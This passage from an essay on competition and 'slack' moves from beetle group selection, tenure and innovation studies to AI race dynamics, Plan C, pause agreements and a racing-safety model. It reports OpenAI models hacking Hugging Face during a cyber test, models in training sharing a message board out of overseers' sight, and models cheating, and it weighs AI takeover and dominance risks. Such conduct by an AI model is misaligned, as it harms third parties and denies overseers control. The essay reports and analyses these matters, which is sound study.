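### The beetles did more than eat each other

Alexander describes an experiment to show how group selection fails without shared rules. Scientists killed off groups of insects that grew too numerous and rewarded groups that stayed small, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, he writes, the insects began eating one another's offspring.

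Michael Wade's *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976) reports the experiment, and its results support group selection more than Alexander suggests. Wade kept flour beetles in sets of 48 populations and started each population with 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults and founded new populations. In one set he bred from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control set, every population founded its own successor.

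The control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to around 50 over nine rounds, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals. The populations under group selection diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, sometimes by more than 200 percent. Some of the populations bred for small size were more cannibalistic than the controls, but others developed more slowly or had lower fertility. Lower fertility is the restraint that Alexander says the insects failed to evolve.

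Wade could select among whole populations because the 16 founders of each population differed by chance from the founders of the others, and inbreeding kept those differences from disappearing quickly. No beetle enforced a rule on any other, so group selection doesn't strictly need rules and punishment. But here it needed an experimenter who discarded many populations every 37 days. Wild foxes mix more freely, and nobody removes whole groups of them at regular intervals.

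### Tenure as a rule that creates slack

Alexander's main human example is a scientist who could either pursue a three-stage research program, in which only the last stage yields a great discovery, or write fashionable papers that nobody will remember in ten years. If the university reviews jobs every year, a scientist who writes fashionable papers has five by the first review, while one who pursues the ambitious program is halfway through stage one and loses the job.

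A university can change this by giving good researchers tenure. Alexander reasons that since universities compete for reputation, they should converge on whatever rules produce the best work. He adds that this is probably too optimistic, because politics and resistance to change get in the way.

The history of tenure doesn't fit this account well. Europe's oldest universities date to the eleventh century and went without modern tenure for most of their existence. Universities without it did not die out and get replaced by universities that had it. In the United States, professors organized to get tenure, largely to protect their freedom and their jobs. The American Association of University Professors, founded in 1915, fought dismissals over unpopular opinions. In 1940, it and an association of colleges agreed on a statement of principles that most institutions came to follow.

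Alexander could answer that successful rules can also spread without any group dying, because groups copy them from each other, as companies do. But for this to support his argument, tenure would have to visibly help universities, and for the reason he gives. It might instead help a university mainly by attracting famous professors who bring in grants, and then it would spread even if it didn't improve anyone's research.

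A commenter on *Studies on Slack* raised a more basic problem. Selfish researchers with secure jobs may spend their time on video games, and those with moderately secure jobs will write just enough fashionable papers to stay employed. Slack leads to discoveries only if the person who gets it wants to make them. This problem doesn't apply to the eyeless animals, because random mutation doesn't depend on what an animal wants.

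### Japanese cars and Roman axes

The Japanese car industry is Alexander's best example of protection followed by competition. In his account, which he invites readers to correct, Japan's carmakers could not have survived competition with established Western firms after the Second World War. High tariffs gave Nissan and Toyota time to develop, and Toyota found a more efficient way to build cars. American tariffs were low enough for Japanese cars to sell in the United States, where they took customers from American firms until those firms adopted Japanese methods.

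The better method might never have developed without Japan's tariffs, and it would have spread more slowly if American tariffs had been high. This arrangement is also closer to what the tunneling formula favors than a general easing of competition would be, because Japan's tariffs protected the industry while it was developing but left it to compete abroad once it had developed.

One success can't show how often protection works. India also shielded its carmakers for decades, and the Hindustan Ambassador, based on a British design from the 1950s, stayed in production until 2014. Japan's carmakers, by contrast, competed hard with one another while tariffs protected them from imports.

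Alexander illustrates the same balance with Civilization, a strategy game in which players build empires. A player can put everything into an early attack with axes or spend the early game on pottery, trade and learning. If Rome attacks and China builds, Rome wins on a small map, but on a large one China has walls and longbows by the time the Romans arrive.

Now suppose Rome and China are neighbors and the Aztecs are alone across an ocean. Rome and China must be strong every turn, so neither can accept being 10 percent weaker next turn to become 100 percent stronger ten turns later. The Aztecs can, and they eventually sail over and conquer both. If a fourth player, the Inca, shares the Aztecs' continent, each pair of neighbors has a reason to sign a peace treaty and build up their strength, because a continent at war will lose to one at peace.

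By Alexander's own theory, the treaty is vulnerable to cheating. If Rome keeps it and China breaks it, China conquers the whole continent, and no ruler above them can punish China. The overseas threat makes peace more valuable to both players, but each still has to trust the other.

He also doubts that complete peace is best. He quotes Orson Welles's line that Italy under the Borgias had bloodshed and the Renaissance, while centuries of Swiss peace produced the cuckoo clock. He then turns to ancient Greece, whose mountains kept any one city from conquering the rest, and to Macedonia, which emerged from that region and conquered everything around it. He warns twice that this is ungrounded amateur speculation. The warning is fair, because Switzerland was smaller and poorer than Italy, and with so few cases almost any level of competition can look ideal in hindsight.

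### Evidence from firms and laboratories

Alexander notes that Xerox and Bell Labs produced an extraordinary number of inventions while Xerox and AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, held monopolies. Monopolists can afford research that won't pay off for twenty years. But a monopoly also gets credit for nearly everything its industry invents. A monopoly that makes ten inventions a year looks more creative than any of ten successor firms that make two each, although the successors together make twenty. Alexander has no opinion on whether strict antitrust laws help or hurt a country.

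Economists have looked for the middle level he describes. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how little firms could charge above cost, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition.

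The curve has the shape Alexander predicts, but the explanation for it is different. When rivals are level, more competition gives each a stronger reason to get ahead. When one firm leads, more competition reduces what the others could earn by catching up, so they stop trying. The model concerns the size of the reward for innovating, while the problem for Alexander's eyeless animals is surviving long enough to get the reward.

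The curve has also proved hard to reproduce. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found that more competition went with slightly less innovation among American manufacturers. A year later, Juan Correa and Carmine Ornaghi, also using American data, found that it went with more. The best level of competition may vary by industry and period, or the British result may be partly due to its authors' choice of measures. Either way, it would be rash to set a target level of competition based on this research.

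In 2020, Alexander welcomed the Long-Term Stock Exchange as an experiment in slack, but it has been less informative than he hoped. He expected it to give long-term shareholders extra influence. Instead, its listing rules called for company policies on matters such as long-term strategy and executive pay. Trading began in September 2020, and the first two companies, Asana and Twilio, listed there in August 2021. Both kept their listings on the New York Stock Exchange, so they remained exposed to the short-term pressures the new exchange was supposed to relieve.

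The best evidence for Alexander comes from biomedical research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Howard Hughes institute funds scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH grants in the study had shorter review cycles, required specific results and were harder to renew after a failure.

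The institute's scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 percent as the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. They also had more flops and moved into newer topics, as one would expect of people who can accept worse results for a while in pursuit of better ones. The study could not assign funding at random, and the institute also provides generous funding, so longer deadlines may not explain the whole difference. The institute also chooses scientists who have already done outstanding work, and such people are unusually likely to use their freedom for research.

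## What the two arguments imply for AI races

*Studies on Slack* does not discuss AI races, in which companies or states compete to build more capable AI first, and Mowshowitz explicitly excludes them from his optimism. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* he writes that people see the incentives to ruin things every day and answer "not today", but that this "won't cut it against an AGI", meaning an AI with at least human-level general ability. He makes his case only for shorter-term problems that involve nothing so powerful.

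Until somebody builds an AGI, though, the competitors are companies and governments run by people. Both arguments can apply to them, but neither Mowshowitz nor Alexander took them that far at the time. Both have since written about the race itself, especially in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree.

### Where the authors stand now

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes an early post in which Alexander feared that safety advocates would mainly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so that reckless developers would build advanced AI first.

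Alexander still prefers a pause to a race. In a passage that Ben Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If both fail, he does not want the more careful side to surrender. He therefore opposes what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that the companies most concerned about safety should stop, and their worried employees should quit, whatever their rivals do.

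His fallback is "Plan C", which Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes and then argues against in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, the careful companies build the largest lead they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together to work on safety, and they release the result at the last moment before the others catch up.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a global pause would be best, that it probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes therefore depend on the fallback. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop will help even Plan C. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which he wrote earlier in 2026, said that a full pause was not yet warranted but soon might be, and that the industry should prepare to slow down. He also wrote there that he did not expect to like the results of uncontrolled Darwinian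 selection.

Mowshowitz was calmer than Alexander about competition in 2019 but is now more sympathetic to stopping. Neither has obviously contradicted himself. Mowshowitz always made an exception for AGI. Alexander argued in 2014 that those who withdraw from a competition alone usually lose, and he hoped that a superintelligent AI with good values would win. Plan C is one way to try for that.

### Few developers, but perhaps an enormous prize

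Competition in AI is far from perfect by the standards Mowshowitz applied to farmers' markets. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and entry is expensive. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Alexander guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, and mentioned job offers of up to $1 billion for a single researcher. These barriers protect established companies and should give them some slack. Their technical advances may protect them less, since Alexander writes that most soon spread or get stolen.

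The same spending could also be a sign of the money-losing contests that Mowshowitz calls super-perfect competition. The right description depends on what the winner gets. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander asked who "won" electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. A developer that slows down loses some sales if AI resembles electricity, but may lose everything if the first superintelligence brings lasting dominance.

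A company's slack depends partly on how much finishing first is worth. Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 billion a year, and a six-month delay would lower its chance of finishing first by 5 percentage points. If finishing first is worth an extra $20 billion, the delay costs $1 billion on average, which the company can easily afford. If it is worth an extra $1 trillion, the delay costs $50 billion on average, or five years of profit. The company has much slack only in the first case, even though the number of rivals and the barriers to entry are the same in both.

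People inside the industry mostly describe the second case. In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of the leading companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that such warnings are not marketing, because many company leaders gave them before they had companies and researchers with no stake in the industry are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the fear of AI is sincere, but people can sincerely overestimate how much a delay would hurt them.

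The amount of slack also depends on which rival a developer is worried about. In late 2025 Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much AI computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. The safety rules under discussion would have added 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, reducing the tenfold advantage to about 9.8, while selling advanced chips to China would have reduced it to about two. The gap between the two countries' models has since looked smaller, and by late 2026 the best openly released Chinese models were only months behind.

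US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a much harsher conclusion in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying "We can't pause," because China would not. Even a lead of a few months leaves room for rules that cost 2 percent, though not for a year's pause. American companies have less room to slow down when competing with one another. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks they are in a prisoner's dilemma mainly with each other and less so with China. That would be the easier problem, because they all answer to the same government.

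### Who could make a slowdown stick

Two-layer selection needs rules that restrain the competitors, and AI developers have tried to supply their own. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta promised to stop development under certain conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted all three promises in a 2026 letter to the companies, which Mowshowitz reprints, and demanded that they keep them.

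In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO". Alexander's 2014 argument implies that companies will abandon a promise that disadvantages only those that keep it. One reversal is weak confirmation of this, since a company can also abandon a policy because it now thinks the policy is bad.

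An agreement among several companies would spread the burden. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem*, asks what is so difficult about it, given that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and all say that AI is dangerous. She has a point, because cheating is easier to deter in a small group. One neighbor's retaliation barely hurts a cheat among a thousand fish farmers, but a cheat among four AI companies would provoke rivals who could make it lose the whole race. However, companies outside the pact would keep working, so the pact could last only about as long as its members' lead over them.

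An agreement among developers to slow down might also be illegal. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, while Altman, who heads OpenAI, said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown". The allegation is unproven, but it shows a difficulty with the existing outer layer, since antitrust law binds the developers and is meant to keep them competing.

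Hammond would use a different law. He proposes that the companies could form a consortium with limited antitrust protection under section 708 of the US Defense Production Act. The consortium would pay for independent testing, report incidents and enforce coordinated delays. It would be close to a King of the Lake, with its authority coming from the government's permission. It would bind only companies in the United States, and Hammond leaves China for later.

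Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks a company doesn't need to wait for any of this. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one developer stop work on new capabilities, move those staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. A company with a six-month lead could try this for three months and still be ahead. The hard part is judging whether others have followed. Irving notes that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence, and the employees who signed the open letter wrote that the world still lacks the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

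Irving also denies that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is great enough, he argues, stopping is better for a company even when others continue, and each company that stops makes stopping easier for the next. Mowshowitz, commenting on this view before the dispute over SURA, wrote that he did not think the danger had reached that point, but that he was much less sure of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

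### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

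Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.8, its only rival's is 0.5, and both teams know these capabilities. A rival that takes no precautions scores 0.5, so the leader must keep its own safety just under 0.3 to win. The risk of disaster is then more than 0.7, even though the more capable team has won.

Less enmity makes the race much safer, because the rival then has something to lose by being reckless. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake the leader, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which gives it a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.3 on average. The rival therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety, and the risk of disaster falls to 0.4. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of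 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters." Taken literally, that implies an enmity of about 1, at which the rival has no reason to hold back.

The formulas also give the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. The table assumes that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

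| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does letting the teams know their positions. Teams that know nothing about their positions settle on a moderate level of safety, but two teams that know they are almost tied will each give up nearly all of theirs. This is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants AI companies to publish more about their progress. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and without trust the teams are unlikely to reach an agreement that would make the race unnecessary.

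The leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone and it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company can earn money by releasing an AI system early, and may not believe the risk is high. The model therefore gives an upper limit on how much safety a lead allows, and a developer may choose less.

OpenAI's behavior has been mixed. Mowshowitz reports that the company decided its Astra model had reached a critical threshold of danger, locked it down and took extra precautions. Altman still meant to release it soon, and the company has since released models under that name. Around the same time, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote that, as far as he knew, only about 20 of more than 1,000 people were working on how to keep AI safe once it improves itself. If that is right, OpenAI was using very little of its lead to work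 on the problem that Plan C is supposed to save the lead for.

Buterin's deeper objection to Plan C comes from Alexander's older essay "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons", which recommends methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing works equally well for both, and every company that considers itself the careful one can justify it. In the model, a leader that raises its capability from 0.8 to 0.9 can take more safety precautions only if its rival stays at 0.5. If the rival speeds up to 0.6, the lead is still 0.3, and both will build dangerous AI sooner.

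Alexander defends his position by arguing that a person can hate war and still not want good Ukrainian soldiers to desert while the other side fights on. Pace answers with an analogy in which Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a militia is arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that can stop the cartels should stop the militia as well. The two analogies differ mainly in whether anyone can stop both sides. Ukraine has no such authority above it, but American AI companies do, so Alexander's analogy fits a race with China better than a race among those companies.

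### When one failure may be the last

Mowshowitz's other reason for optimism in 2019 was that something better replaces systems that collapse, but this requires survivors. In Alexander's example, solar flares spare the few animals with shields. An AI that killed everyone would kill careful developers along with careless ones, so caution would not be selected for. Selection between groups fails for the same reason, because a group with better rules would die along with the group that caused the disaster.

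People can still learn from smaller failures. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The investigation revealed that, for months, models in training had had access to what amounted to a shared message board. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI consciously slowed its development, and he became less sure that a full pause would be premature. This is roughly how his theory should work, as long as the small failures come first, resemble the large ones and leave people enough time to respond.

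Hammond expects the time between new models to shrink. Human delays used to leave months between them, an unplanned form of slack in which researchers could test the last model and everyone else could adapt. He predicts that once AI does all the research, advances that now take three to six months will come at least every day.

If each such advance carried a 2 percent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 35 of them without one would be about 49 percent. Those 35 advances would take five weeks at one a day but more than seventeen years at two a year, and over those years people might learn to reduce the risk.

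### The case for keeping rivals

A single dominant developer would also be dangerous. In the model, a leader facing an enmity of 1 can take every precaution only if its lead is 1, the full range of capability in the table. A company or state that far ahead might build AI safely and then use it to rule everyone else. Rivals with comparable AI could resist. Mowshowitz discussed the dangers of both racing and dominance in *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*. He also concedes that a body with the power to slow AI down deserves suspicion, but he doubts that leaving nobody in charge would preserve a free society once machines outperform people at everything.

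Competition also rewards products that work. A business will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its files or attacks its suppliers, just as Alexander's coffee drinkers will not keep buying bad coffee. In both cases, this protects only against faults that customers can see. Shavit complained that companies tend to patch whatever kind of cheating their latest model has shown. That makes the next product usable while the underlying problem grows, and Mowshowitz agrees that such narrow fixes risk hiding it.

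### Values that compete badly

Even a successful agreement among today's developers might not be enough in the long run. In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that "Meditations on Moloch" blurs two problems together. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race. Coordination can solve this problem because everyone would prefer a way out. In the second, some values win more often than others, and the winners don't want to stop.

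Carlsmith doubts that good agents can always copy whatever strategy works, win, and then use what they gain for better things. People who dismiss the second problem usually assume they can. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, but an agent that wanted to use the galaxy would not. Nobody can make a pact with a locust, because it likes the race. Good agents may also lose because they refuse to lie, stop to think, or have to protect fragile human beings.

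The remedy would be to prevent anyone from creating such agents, or to keep them from growing powerful. That takes a lot of control over what others build, and Carlsmith fears it could end in tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures probably need it. He grants that a world of locusts might not be worthless, since locusts intelligent enough to build spaceships might be conscious. One reader of the transcript thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in space. If they do, good agents could hold their territory without controlling anyone else's.

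This problem limits what even a perfect slowdown could achieve. Companies that agreed to build AI more slowly would have more time to make it safe, but they would also need to decide which kinds of AI nobody should ever build and who would enforce that decision.
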